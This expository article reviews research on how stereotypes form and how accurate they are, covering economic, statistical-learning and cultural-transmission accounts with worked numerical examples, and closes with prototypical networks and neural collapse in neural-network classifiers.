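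In a second simulation, two groups varied equally in their real preferences, but the observer met members of one group more often. The best code described the rarer group in less detail, so the observer underestimated how much its members differed. The bias was strongest when the observer's capacity was fairly low but not minimal, and it disappeared when the two groups were equally common. The simulations involved no human participants, so they show only that limited memory and unequal contact could be enough to make a less familiar group seem more uniform than it is.

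## When does a stereotype describe a group well?

A stereotype summarises a group of people, much as a prototype summarises a category such as dogs. Researchers disagree about how accurate stereotypes usually are and why people use them.

### Three accounts of stereotyping

Economists, starting with Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973, explain stereotyping as *statistical discrimination*. An employer who can't see how skilled an applicant is uses the average skill of the applicant's group instead. Gary Becker studied the alternative, taste-based discrimination, in which employers, workers or customers dislike dealing with a group. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) opens its survey of the field with these two kinds of model.

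In Phelps's version, the employer has an imperfect test and makes the best prediction from it:

predicted skill = r × test score + (1 − r) × group average,

where r is the reliability of the test, from 0 to 1. Suppose two applicants both score 70, but average skill is 60 in one applicant's home town and 50 in the other's. If r is 0.5, the employer predicts 65 for the applicant from the more skilled town and 60 for the other. If r is 0.9, the predictions are 69 and 68. They are right on average, but two people with the same score get different treatment because of where they come from. The difference shrinks as the employer learns more about each person.

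Borjas and Goldberg explain in *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market* that, in Arrow's model, equally productive workers can earn different wages when screening is costly and employers expect different things of different groups. Such expectations can also come true, because members of a group have less reason to pay for training if employers expect little of them.

Many sociologists have treated stereotypes as false and insulting beliefs that serve the believer's prejudices or the interests of a powerful group. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, accept that this may be right in some important cases, such as American stereotypes of black people, which have roots in slavery and continuing discrimination. But they point out that some stereotypes are flattering and others are fairly accurate ("Swedes are blond"). Stereotypes also change. Americans stereotyped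 Jews as uneducated in the early twentieth century and as high achievers in the early twenty-first.

Psychologists offer a third account, in which a stereotype is a simplified theory of a group that saves mental effort. It contains a "kernel of truth" because it picks out real differences between groups, though it may exaggerate them. Bordalo and colleagues modelled this idea mathematically. They thought the economists' account couldn't explain inaccurate stereotypes, because it assumes that people know the true averages.

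### What a correct average says about one person

Even someone who knows the true group averages may learn little from them about an individual. In the mathematics part of the 2013 SAT, an American university entrance test, men averaged 531 and women 499 out of 800. If scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 120 points, a randomly chosen man would outscore a randomly chosen woman only 57 per cent of the time.

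Someone who guessed the overall average of 515 for everyone would have a typical error of 121.1 points. Guessing 531 for each man and 499 for each woman would reduce it only to 120. For two groups of equal size, the share of the variation that group membership accounts for is

(D/2)² / [(D/2)² + s²],

where D is the difference between the averages and s is the standard deviation within each group. Here it is less than 2 per cent. If the averages were 240 points apart, it would be half, and a random man would outscore a random woman 92 per cent of the time. So the same kind of belief, equally correct about the averages, can be nearly useless or very informative about a person.

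### Why distinctive traits come to mind

In the model, people remember how common each trait is in a group but don't recall all the traits equally well. The traits that come to mind most easily are the *representative* ones, which are much more common in the group than in some comparison group. Representativeness, an idea that Bordalo and colleagues took from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, is a ratio:

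R(trait) = Pr(trait | group) / Pr(trait | comparison group).

People then overestimate traits with high ratios and underestimate traits with low ones. In one version of the model, the believed frequency of a trait is

Pr(trait | group) × R(trait)^θ,

divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the traits, so that the beliefs add up to 1. The number θ measures how far representativeness distorts beliefs. At θ = 0 people know the true frequencies.

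Bordalo and colleagues use the stereotype that Florida's residents are elderly as an example. The table gives their 2010 census figures, with the ratios and the beliefs that the formula produces for two values of θ.

| Age | Florida | United States | Ratio | Belief if θ = 1 | Belief if θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 29.3% | 23.5% |
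| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 27.1% | 25.5% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 22.6% | **36.0%** |

People over 65 are the smallest of the four age groups in Florida, but they have the highest ratio. With θ = 3, someone would believe that this group is the largest. In a cruder version of the model, people recall only a few of the most representative traits. Someone who recalled only the two oldest age groups would believe that 39 per cent of Floridians are over 65.

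Only about 10 per cent of Irish people have red hair, but people guess a higher share. Confusing this share with the share of red-haired people who are Irish would not explain the error. Ireland is so small that very few of the world's red-haired people are Irish, so this confusion would make people guess too low.

The model implies that stereotypes are most misleading when groups are alike. If both groups have the same most common trait, a less common trait must distinguish them. Stereotypes work better when groups differ in their most common traits, as with blond Swedes and darker-haired Europeans. For traits that vary by degree, if the ratio of one group's frequency to the other's rises steadily from low values to high ones, the believed averages are always further apart than the true ones. In the SAT example, men were twice as likely as women to get a perfect score, so the model implies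 that people would exaggerate the small difference in averages.

Stereotypes should also depend on which group is used for comparison. Next to other Europeans, the Irish stand out for red hair, but next to the Scots they stand out more for being Catholic. In *Stereotypes*, an earlier version of the work, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2014) suggest that people may think of college athletes as weak students when comparing them with other students, and as not very strong when comparing them with professional athletes.

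### Neglecting the base rate

The same mechanism can explain a well-known mistake in probability. Suppose 5 per cent of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and 5 per cent of those who don't. Of 10,000 people, 450 sick people and 475 healthy people would test positive, so someone with a positive result has a 49 per cent chance of being sick. People who guess much higher are neglecting the *base rate*, which is how common the disease is.

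The model treats people who test positive as a group and compares them with people who test negative. Being sick is about 88 times as common in the first group as in the second, so mainly sick people come to mind. Even with θ at 0.5, the believed chance of being sick after a positive test rises from 49 to 93 per cent. Beliefs about people who test negative stay almost correct, because nearly all of them are healthy.

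Some other models simply give the base rate too little weight, and can imply that a negative test makes a person less confident of being healthy than before. The model of Bordalo and colleagues rules this out, though they knew of no experiment that tested the difference.

### Changing only the comparison group

To test whether the comparison group matters, Bordalo and colleagues showed 301 people drawings of 25 girls and 25 boys in coloured T-shirts for 15 seconds. The girls wore 13 purple shirts and 12 green ones. For some participants, the boys wore the same mixture. For others, the boys wore 13 purple shirts and 12 blue ones, so only girls wore green. Participants answered a few unrelated questions and then said which colour was most common in each group, with a reward for accuracy.

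There was always one more purple shirt than shirts of the other colour. When the two groups wore the same colours, 35 per cent of answers named the less common colour as the most common, and people on average thought they had seen 0.54 more purple shirts than shirts of the other colour. When the less common colour appeared in only one group, 46 per cent of answers named it as the most common, and people on average thought they had seen 0.72 fewer purple shirts than shirts of the other colour. The girls' shirts were the same in both conditions, so the boys' shirts must have affected beliefs about the girls.

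The effect was much weaker than the formula with θ predicts. No boy in the second condition wore green, so the ratio for green was infinite, and for any θ above 0 the formula predicts that people would think all the girls wore green. A milder version of the model uses only the order of the ratios, and multiplies the odds of each less representative trait by a constant between 0 and 1. A constant of about 0.87 would match the average estimate.

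Bordalo and colleagues ran several other versions of the experiment with more than 1,000 people in total. The results went in the predicted direction in five of six samples with unordered traits, such as colours, but in only three of five with ordered traits, where the pooled effect could have been due to chance. The experiments show that the comparison can distort what people remember about a group, but not that it always does.

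### Democrats and Republicans

Bordalo and colleagues also used two surveys to examine beliefs about real political groups in the United States. In one, 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives answered 45 moral questions on a scale from 1 to 6, giving either their own position or that of a typical liberal or conservative. In the other, a long-running national election survey, over 20,000 people placed themselves and the two parties on a scale from 1 to 7 on ten issues in various years.

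In 109 of the 111 comparisons, people thought the two sides were further apart than they were. The average exaggeration was 0.62 points. To a first approximation, the model predicts

believed average of a group = (1 + k) × its true average − k × the other group's true average,

where k is greater than 0. The difference between the two believed averages is then 1 + 2k times the real one. Someone with correct beliefs about conservatives would have no reason to place them differently because of what liberals think, but people did. On these scales, higher numbers are more conservative. When conservatives' own average stayed the same and the liberal average was a point higher, people placed conservatives about 0.58 points lower.

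The distortion was larger when a group's most distinctive answers were far from its most common one. Conservatives averaged 4.21 when asked whether it matters that someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person, but people guessed that their average was 3.15. Few conservatives said that this was irrelevant, but that answer was much more common among them than among liberals. When the question was whether it can ever be right to kill a human being, conservatives' most distinctive answer was also their most common one, and people's guess was off by only 0.09. The best predictions came from assuming that people ignored only the two or three least representative positions, so the distortion was moderate.

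The election survey compared beliefs about where a party stands with the views of ordinary liberals and conservatives, which is a weakness because a party can be more extreme than its supporters. But the moral questions were about typical people, and the exaggeration there was slightly larger, at 0.66 points against 0.59. Neither survey could vary the comparison group, so the evidence that comparison causes the distortion still comes from the T-shirt study.

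### How accurate are stereotypes in general?

Political stereotypes may not be typical of stereotypes in general. Bordalo and colleagues quote the psychologist David Schneider's view that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate". According to *Unasked Questions* (Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt, 2018), social scientists were interested in stereotypes for about 70 years before anyone asked whether they were inaccurate.

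In *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, Jussim argues that stereotypes can't all be false, because then it would be wrong both to believe that two groups differ and to believe that they don't. He reports that more than 50 studies have compared people's beliefs about groups with data such as census figures. Nearly all the correlations are above 0.5 when beliefs are averaged over many people, and about half are for individuals' own beliefs. Fewer than 5 per cent of effects in social psychology are that large. The two exceptions he names are political stereotypes, which exaggerate, and beliefs about national character, which often disagree with personality tests.

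Alice Eagly and Judith Hall found a similar pattern in their review of 57 studies of gender stereotypes published between 1975 and 2021, as reported in *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025). In 673 comparisons, people were right 85 per cent of the time about whether men or women scored higher on a trait. The average correlation with the real differences was 0.77 for the pooled beliefs of a study's participants and 0.54 for individuals. People tended to overestimate differences in personality, behaviour and social attitudes, and to underestimate differences in cognitive abilities, occupations and academic performance. These underestimates are a problem for the model of Bordalo and colleagues as a general account, since it predicts exaggeration.

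The meaning of a high correlation depends on the kind of error. Suppose 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the people in three groups are graduates, and three people guess these percentages as follows.

| Guesses | Correlation with the truth | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50 | 1 | 6.7 points |
| 50, 60, 70 | 1 | 30 points |
| 31, 30, 29 | −1 | 7.3 points |

The correlation measures whether someone ranks the groups correctly and spaces them in the right proportions. It stays at 1 even if they double every difference or rate every group far too high by the same amount. The average error catches both mistakes, but it makes someone who reverses the order look nearly as accurate as someone who exaggerates the differences. Counting how often people get the direction right ignores the size of the difference.

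Averaging many people's beliefs also gives a more accurate result than most individuals' beliefs, because independent errors cancel out. If all the errors behind the individual correlation of 0.54 were independent, pooling 30 people would raise it to about 0.96. The pooled correlation is only 0.77, probably because people share some of their mistakes, although errors in the benchmarks would lower it too. The pooled figure describes what a culture believes, but a person judging a job applicant has only their own belief. Jussim's comparison with other effects in social psychology is also generous, because many of those effects concern individual behaviour, which varies more than averages do.

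The benchmarks can be wrong as well. Census figures are a good standard for beliefs about who completes college. For beliefs about personality, researchers often rely on how people describe themselves, and those descriptions may reflect the same stereotypes or a comparison with neighbours. Jussim notes that national stereotypes often look more accurate when judged against other standards. Samples can also mislead, since students at one university may not represent the group that a stereotype is about.

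Most of these measures concern averages, so they don't show whether people know how much group members vary. Someone who knew that men average 531 and women 499 on the SAT, but thought that nearly everyone scored within ten points of their group's average, would still be wrong about most people's scores. *Perceived Versus Meta-Analytic Effect Sizes* describes an early attempt to deal with this, in which researchers asked people how much men and women vary as well as how much their averages differ. People did not uniformly overestimate gender differences.

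### Percentages and general statements

Bian and Cimpian object that people may not use percentage estimates when they stereotype. Many beliefs about categories are *generic*, meaning they concern the category as a whole and not any number of its members. People accept that "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1 per cent do, and reject "books are paperbacks", although most are. When people hear an unfamiliar generic statement, they tend to assume it applies to more than 90 per cent of the category. So people can accept a generic statement on weak evidence, and those who then hear it from them can wrongly infer that the evidence is strong.

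One study asked people how strongly they expected an unfamiliar member of a category to have a trait. Whether people accepted the generic statement that the category's members have the trait predicted their expectations better than their estimates of the percentage that have it did, with an effect 53 per cent larger. People may also keep believing generic statements after seeing counterexamples. Four-year-olds who heard that "pagons", an invented category, are friendly were just as likely to expect new pagons to be friendly after seeing an unfriendly one.

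Jussim replied that Bian and Cimpian had no data on how many stereotypes are generic and had not tested any stereotype for accuracy. They claimed, for example, that more people accept the generic statement that Muslims are terrorists than the statement that Muslims are female, although far more Muslims are female than are terrorists. Jussim answered that their source supported this only with quotations from politicians and a rise in hate crimes. He also doubted that people who accept a generic statement mean that it is true of everyone. For example, he agrees that Alaska is cold but knows that it has warm days. He concedes that almost any belief that all members of a group are the same is false.

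The studies Jussim cites show that people know something about groups, because their estimates correlate with the real frequencies. They don't show how much people rely on that knowledge when they meet someone. On that question, Jussim cites evidence that people rely heavily on clear information about an individual when they have it, and that stereotypes matter more when such information is missing or ambiguous. Studies that tested whether relying on a stereotype helps usually found that it did, but he considers them too few to support a general conclusion.

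An accurate stereotype may also give a poor explanation of the difference it describes. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) reports that, across nations, people believed more strongly that women are the kinder, more caring gender where jobs such as teaching were more segregated by sex. People may correctly observe who does the caring work and conclude that women are caring by nature. Bian and Cimpian report that people tend to hear generic statements as descriptions of something deep in the group. A survey that measures only how common a trait is can't detect this mistaken explanation.

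### Limited memory and real differences

Psychologists have long argued over whether people stereotype to save mental effort. According to Taylor-Davies and Quillien, one side says they do, citing experiments in which people stereotyped more when they had other demands on their attention. The other side replies that people use a category when it fits real differences that matter for their goals, and that categories can make useful information easier to find.

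Taylor-Davies and Quillien's results suggest that both sides are partly right. The observer they simulated kept mainly group labels when memory was short and groups differed sharply. Their approach, which they call *resource-rational*, is to work out the best use of a limited capacity. They varied the observer's capacity and the ratio of within-group to between-group variation, then measured how much information about each person's group label and past choices the most efficient code kept.

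Even when groups differed sharply, the observer relied on the label most at moderate capacity. It could keep little about either the label or the past choices with almost no capacity, and it kept much of both with high capacity. The observer used the label less when people in the same group differed a lot, because the label was then a poor guide. In the SAT example, the variation within groups is about 56 times the variation between them, so the label would hardly be worth storing.

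If people behave like this observer, distraction should increase stereotyping mainly where groups really differ, and extreme overload might reduce it. This would be hard to test because researchers cannot easily control how much mental capacity someone has available.

In the model of Bordalo and colleagues, limited capacity explains why people remember only a few things about a group, but not why they exaggerate differences. An efficient code for Floridians' ages, for example, would not exaggerate the share of elderly people. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that noticing contrasts may help people detect changes quickly, as it does in vision, but they did not work this out formally. Their model also exaggerates only real differences, so it can't explain stereotypes about groups that don't differ.

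The simulation leaves out motives such as loyalty to one's own group, and it puts each person in exactly one group with a visible label. It also gives the observer the true distribution of preferences in every group. It can therefore show when an accurate stereotype is worth using, but not how people come to believe a false one.

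## How do false stereotypes form when groups do not differ?

A tendency to exaggerate real differences can't explain why people see differences between groups that are alike. Psychologists have usually explained such beliefs by motives, such as wanting to think well of one's own group or to justify its power, or by limits on memory and attention. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, argue that people can form false beliefs without either, by choosing whom to meet according to how earlier meetings went.

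### Choosing whom to meet

Suppose a newcomer to a city asks one stranger a day for a small favour. The strangers belong to four groups. Members of every group help 90 per cent of the time, but the newcomer doesn't know this. She wants as much help as she can get. Each day she must decide whether to go back to a group that has helped her or try one she knows less about.

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths modelled her choices with *Thompson sampling*, a method that dates from 1933. It works in three steps:

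1. For each group, she keeps track of how probable every possible rate of helping is. At first she considers all rates from 0 to 1 equally probable.
2. Each day, she draws one rate at random for each group, according to those probabilities, and asks someone from the group with the highest draw.
3. She updates the probabilities for that group when she sees whether the person helped.

After s helpful and f unhelpful meetings with a group, she expects a fraction (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) of further meetings with it to be helpful. The table shows what happens if she starts with the red group and has met nobody from the other three.

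| Meetings with the red group | Expected rate, red | Expected rate, each other group | Chance of choosing red next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One, helpful | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Two, both helpful | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two, only one helpful | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Ten, all helpful | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Because almost everyone helps, her first choice usually helps her, and each success makes her more likely to choose the same group again. She loses nothing by this, since no other group would have helped her more often. But she learns little about the other three groups, and her estimates for them stay well below the true rate.

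In 50 simulated games of 40 rounds, agents using Thompson sampling mostly met one group and estimated that it was better than the rest. Agents that met people at random judged all four groups about equally helpful. When the groups did differ, with helpfulness rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, Thompson sampling found the best group and estimated most of the rates accurately.

The newcomer's low estimates reflect ignorance more than dislike. She started by expecting 0.5 from every group. If she had expected 0.9 instead, she would have been right about the groups she never met. She still thinks any rate is possible for an untried group, so reporting only "50 out of 100" for that group would greatly overstate her certainty.

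### Experiments in Toma City

To test whether people behave like this, the researchers introduced online participants to the fictional Toma City, home to four groups called the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis. In each of 40 rounds, participants met one person, who either earned them a point worth one cent or didn't. Afterwards, they estimated how many times out of 100 a member of each group would earn them a point.

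The first experiment had 399 participants in eight conditions. In the two most important, every group had a 90 per cent success rate and participants knew nothing about the groups beforehand. The 55 people who chose for themselves met their favourite group 22 times on average. They estimated success rates of 86, 67, 57 and 42 per cent for the four groups, from best to worst. Another 45 people met each group ten times in an order set by the program, and they estimated 93, 88, 83 and 76 per cent. Ranking anyone's estimates from best to worst produces some gap by chance, so the evidence is the wider gap among people who chose. The effect size, *d*, was 1.14, which is large for psychology; *d* expresses a difference between averages in units of the typical spread among people.

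Choosing whom to meet might itself distort people's impressions by giving them a sense of control. A second experiment had some of its 2,005 participants choose for themselves and others watch a replay of someone else's choices, which separated the effect of choosing from the effect of the resulting meetings.

| What participants did | Estimates, best to worst group | Effect size compared with random meetings |
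|---|---|---|
| Chose whom to meet | 84, 72, 62, 52 | 0.43 |
| Watched another person's choices and their outcomes | 89, 75, 65, 54 | 0.55 |
| Watched another person's choices, with the outcomes shuffled | 91, 79, 70, 59 | 0.43 |
| Met people at random | 90, 84, 77, 68 | – |

People who only watched perceived at least as much difference between the groups as people who chose, so the uneven set of meetings must have caused the false impressions. Shuffling the outcomes reduced the difference only slightly. The effect of choosing was less than half as large as in the first experiment. The second estimate is more trustworthy because it comes from about 500 people in each condition.

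### Warmth and competence

These experiments only explain why people think one group is better than another, but real stereotypes often combine several traits. Americans tend to see Russians as competent but untrustworthy, for example, and Canadians as competent and friendly. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025), in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, added a step in which people generalise from one situation to similar ones.

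In one experiment, 1,310 participants recommended members of the four Toma City groups for 20 real jobs, which differed in social status and in how much trust they require. Members of every group had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at any job. Someone who found that a Reku made a good custodian might then recommend Rekus as cashiers and dishwashers, without learning that they would be equally successful as doctors.

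In a comparison condition, participants watched the city's mayor hire at random. Participants who made their own recommendations spread the jobs less evenly and rated the groups further apart in trustworthiness and competence. One participant mostly recommended Tufas for high-status jobs that need little trust, and concluded that they were competent but not warm. Not everyone showed such a clear pattern, and some behaved quite unlike the model. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to language models.

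### Illusory correlation

People can also reach false conclusions when they have no choice about what they see. *Two Key Studies of Stereotypes*, by Neeson, describes a 1976 experiment in which David Hamilton and Robert Gifford showed 40 American students descriptions of two invented groups. Group A had 26 members and group B had 13. A classroom summary, *Hamilton & Gifford (1976)*, lists 18 positive and 8 negative statements about group A, and 9 positive and 4 negative about group B. The proportions were the same, but the students judged group B to be worse. This is an *illusory correlation*, a perceived link between two unrelated things.

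Hamilton and Gifford proposed that rare things attract attention. Group B and bad behaviour were both rare, so bad behaviour by group B stood out for both reasons and was easier to remember.

Gershman and Cikara (2022), in *Structure learning principles of stereotype change*, show that an observer who gives no extra attention to rare events can make the same mistake. Any sensible estimate from a small sample stays close to what the observer expected beforehand:

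estimate = w × observed average + (1 − w) × starting guess, where w = N / (N + k).

Here N is the number of cases seen and k measures how strongly the observer holds the starting guess. The newcomer in the city followed the same rule, with a starting guess of 0.5 and k equal to 2. With the same starting guess and k equal to 10, an observer will estimate that 64 per cent of group A's behaviour is good and 61 per cent of group B's, though the true figure for both is 69 per cent. If most of the statements had been negative, the smaller group, B, would have looked better.

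According to the formula, the illusion should be weak with very little information, strongest with a moderate amount, and weak again with a lot. Gershman and Cikara cite a 2011 experiment that fits this pattern. But *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* describes two studies from the same year with conflicting results. The illusion disappeared with more training in the first but lasted through even longer training in the second. People gave ratings every few trials in the first study and only at the end in the second, which may have affected the results.

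The formula also seems to predict too small an effect. With Hamilton and Gifford's numbers and a starting guess of one half, it never gives a gap of more than about 3 percentage points, whatever the value of k. In a similar task with 40 people, *The effect of shared distinctiveness on source memory* (2020) reports a gap of 7 points between people's estimates for the rarer and the more common source of negative words. That result only just reached statistical significance, so the true gap could be much smaller. The same experiment gave little support to Hamilton and Gifford's explanation, because people with better memory for where the words came from did not show a stronger illusion.

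Franziska Bott and colleagues argued in 2021 that a statistical model closely related to Gershman and Cikara's can't explain some forms of the illusion. They proposed that people associate whatever is common with whatever else is common. Someone who mostly sees group A and mostly sees good behaviour would then link the two, without counting how often they occur together.

### Bad first impressions

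The newcomer neglected three groups because a fourth satisfied her, not because any of them had treated her badly. Bad experiences create a stronger bias, known as the *hot-stove effect*. In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005), Jerker Denrell explains that people usually keep seeing those they like and avoid those they don't. A mistaken good first impression therefore leads to more meetings, which correct it, while a mistaken bad one leads to fewer and can last indefinitely.

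Suppose that members of some group are pleasant in half of all meetings, and that visitors return only if their first meeting was pleasant. Half the visitors return, and with enough meetings they learn the true rate. The other half never go back and, by the newcomer's formula, continue to expect a pleasant meeting only a third of the time. Averaged over all the visitors, the expected rate is 42 per cent instead of 50, although nobody has reasoned badly. Denrell points out that frequent exposure can change bad impressions, so someone who can't avoid a disliked colleague is more likely to revise their opinion.

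The two kinds of neglect may differ in how long their effects last. *The road not taken* (2026) reports signs of a lasting bias when outcomes were unpleasant, but none when they were pleasant. This supports the hot-stove effect. The impressions formed in Toma City, where outcomes were mostly good, might therefore fade over time.

### Why exceptions may not help

People may keep a stereotype even after meeting a member of the group who contradicts it. Someone who thinks that lawyers are extroverted and then meets an introverted one can revise her belief, or she can decide that this one isn't a normal lawyer. The second response, called *subtyping*, leaves the belief intact, whether it is true or false.

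Gershman and Cikara explain subtyping as a reasonable inference. In their model, an observer works out from people's traits who belongs together, rather than taking groups as given. When she meets someone unusual, she decides whether to start a new group much as a learner in Anderson's rational model decides whether to start a new cluster.

This implies that moderate exceptions should change beliefs most. Suppose the observer has met nine lawyers and then meets one who is less extroverted than their average. The average falls by a tenth of the difference if she counts him as an ordinary lawyer, and otherwise stays the same.

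| Difference from the average | Chance she counts him as an ordinary lawyer | Expected change in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 3 points | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 8 points | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The probabilities here are only illustrative, but Ziva Kunda and Kathryn Oleson found in 1997 that moderate exceptions did change people's stereotypes more than extreme ones. In an earlier study, they found that even an irrelevant detail could protect a stereotype. People who read about an introverted lawyer changed their view of lawyers less if they also learned the size of the lawyer's firm, although other participants had judged firm size unrelated to introversion. The detail seems to have given them a reason to treat this lawyer as a special case.

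The model also accounts for experiments in which people with less attention to spare subtyped less and changed their stereotypes more, perhaps because creating a new group takes effort. But Gershman and Cikara chose the model's settings by hand and compared only the direction of its effects with the data, so their work mainly shows that one mechanism can produce many known results. The model also leaves out motives. In other experiments, people looked for information that would preserve their stereotypes, and negative stereotypes of a group came to mind more readily after one of its members had criticised the participant.

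### How a false belief becomes a shared one

In Toma City, luck determined which group each person preferred, so different people's mistakes would mostly cancel out across a population. But a stereotype, in the usual sense, is shared by many people. Martin, Hutchison and colleagues studied how stereotypes can become shared in *The Spontaneous Formation of Stereotypes via Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2014), using a method like the children's game of telephone.

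The researchers invented aliens that varied in colour, shape and movement, and gave them personality traits at random, so that no feature went with any trait. The first person in each chain tried to learn the traits of some of the aliens. The researchers then taught the next person part of what the first had remembered, including the mistakes, and so on down the chain.

As the information passed from person to person, it became simpler and easier to learn. *How societal stereotypes might form and evolve via cumulative cultural evolution* (Martin, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) reports that by the end of one chain, all the green aliens were arrogant and pushy, while the red ones were shy. People could use such rules to infer the traits of aliens they had never seen, even though the rules had no basis in the original information.

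Small coincidences can grow into false stereotypes because people fill gaps in memory with whatever pattern they have noticed. If four of six green aliens happen to be pushy, a learner who forgets what one of the other two was like may guess that it is pushy too, and the next learner will then see five pushy aliens. Martin and colleagues describe how information is lost because people see only some cases, remember only some of those, and pass on only some of what they remember. A generalisation such as "green aliens are pushy" can survive these losses more easily than a list of what each alien is like.

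The chains show that people can come to share a false stereotype without hostility or loyalty to a group. They leave out much of what happens outside the laboratory, where people choose what to tell one another and members of the stereotyped group can object.

### General statements

Outside the laboratory, people often pass on stereotypes in generic sentences, which tend to sound stronger to a listener than the speaker's evidence warrants. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman published in 2010. Some participants read generic sentences about invented animals, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", and estimated what share of lorches have them. Others read that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of lorches have purple feathers, and judged whether the generic sentence was true.

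People who read the sentence estimated about 95 per cent on average. People who judged whether it was true at different percentages accepted percentages that averaged about 70, which is the score of someone who says "true" at 50, 70 and 90 per cent but not below. The scoring alone doesn't create this gap, because the two averages were about equal when the sentence began with "most".

Cella and colleagues found that the gap was just as large for invented groups of people as for animals. In a separate test without generic sentences, participants expected groups of people to be more varied than kinds of animal, but generic sentences led to equally broad conclusions about both. The participants who judged whether generic sentences were true knew the exact percentages, which speakers rarely do. A speaker whose sample is small or one-sided could pass on a false belief about a group and make the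 supposed trait sound almost universal.

### Reducing false stereotypes

Bai, Griffiths and Fiske tested three ways to encourage exploration, with 807 participants in the hiring task. They paid a bonus for hiring from groups that a participant had rarely tried, lowered every group's chance of success so that people would look further, or made two groups unavailable in most rounds. All three led participants to spread the jobs more evenly and to see smaller differences between the groups, with reductions of 0.34, 0.69 and 0.29 respectively on the researchers' scale. These effects are substantial, given that people who made their own recommendations in the earlier experiment differed by 0.34 from those who watched random hiring.

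None of the three would be easy to use in a real workplace. The researchers expect resistance to paying for demographic diversity, and ethical objections to shutting groups out at random. Their participants were also American online workers, not hiring managers.

More experience of the smaller or avoided group is the remedy for illusory correlation and the hot-stove effect. This may be one reason contact between groups reduces prejudice, but Bai, Fiske and Griffiths say researchers still need to test that explanation directly.

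Researchers have more thoroughly tested ways to prevent subtyping. In several experiments, people changed a stereotype more when the contrary evidence came from several slightly unusual members of the group than when it all came from one very unusual member. Miles Hewstone and Jürgen Hamberger found in 2000 that when they told people to sort the members into several smaller groups, this difference disappeared and stereotypes changed more in both cases. In a 2021 study that Gershman and Cikara cite, Americans read about high-achieving immigrants from Syria, Mexico, Germany and Russia, and then rated the four nationalities more positively, and more alike, than before.

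The work on generic sentences suggests that speakers should say how many members of a group they mean. Listeners who heard "Most lorches have purple feathers" estimated roughly the same percentage of purple-feathered lorches that speakers would require before saying it. But no experiment described here tested whether changing people's wording would keep a false belief from spreading from one speaker to the next.

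## Do neural networks store prototypes?

Psychologists have to infer what people store from their answers and from blood flow in the brain. But researchers can read every number in a neural network, and they can also design one to use averages.

### Networks built to use averages

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, designed such a network for tasks in which a machine gets only a few labelled examples of each unfamiliar class. It works in three steps:

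1. Turn each labelled example into an embedding.
2. Average the embeddings of each class. This average is the class's *centroid*, the machine counterpart of a prototype.
3. Measure the squared distance d from the new item's embedding to each centroid, and calculate

   P(class k | x) = exp(−d(x, k)) / Σ exp(−d(x, j)), summing over every class j.

Apart from the squared distance, this is the exemplar formula with one stored point for each class.

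During training, the network practises on small tasks that use other classes (60 per task for handwritten characters). Training computes each class's centroid from a few examples and adjusts the weights so that further examples land nearer to their own centroid. The network learns embeddings that suit averaging, so its success doesn't show that other networks use averages.

When choosing among 20 unfamiliar Omniglot characters, the network was right 96.0 per cent of the time with one example of each and 98.9 per cent with five. It was less accurate with photographs. When choosing among five unfamiliar kinds of object, it was right 49.4 per cent of the time with one example of each and 68.2 per cent with five. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The *matching network*, an earlier design that compares a new item with every labelled example, scored at most 43.6 per cent with one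 example and 55.3 per cent with five.

These scores don't show how much averaging helps. With one example per class, the centroid is that example, so the two methods are mathematically the same. The six-point lead in that case must come from other choices, such as using the squared distance and training on more classes at once, and those choices also contribute to the lead with five examples.

The method is closer to an ordinary classifier than it looks. If f is the embedding of an item and c is a centroid, then

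−‖f − c‖² = −‖f‖² + 2c·f − ‖c‖²,

where c·f means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The term ‖f‖² is the same for every class, so the nearest centroid is the one with the highest value of 2c·f − ‖c‖². The last layer of an ordinary classifier computes a score of the same form, w·f + b, for each class, with w and b set by training. Any such classifier could therefore behave like a prototype model if training gave it the right weights.

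### Neural collapse

Training can do this without anyone asking for it. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three designs of image classifier on seven datasets. They kept training long after the networks had classified almost every training image correctly. During this late phase, four things happened together:

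- The embeddings of each class's training images shrank towards the class's centroid.
- The centroids moved to equal distances from their overall average, and as far apart from one another as possible. Three classes end up at angles of 120 degrees, four form a regular tetrahedron, and a thousand are all just over 90 degrees apart.
- The last-layer weights for each class became proportional to its centroid.
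- The network's answer became the class with the nearest centroid.

Papyan and colleagues call this *neural collapse*. They proved that, for standard kinds of last layer, the changes in the embeddings and centroids lead to the other two. The last step follows from the formula above, because if all the centroids are equally long, ‖c‖² is the same for each, and the centroid with the largest c·f is also the nearest.

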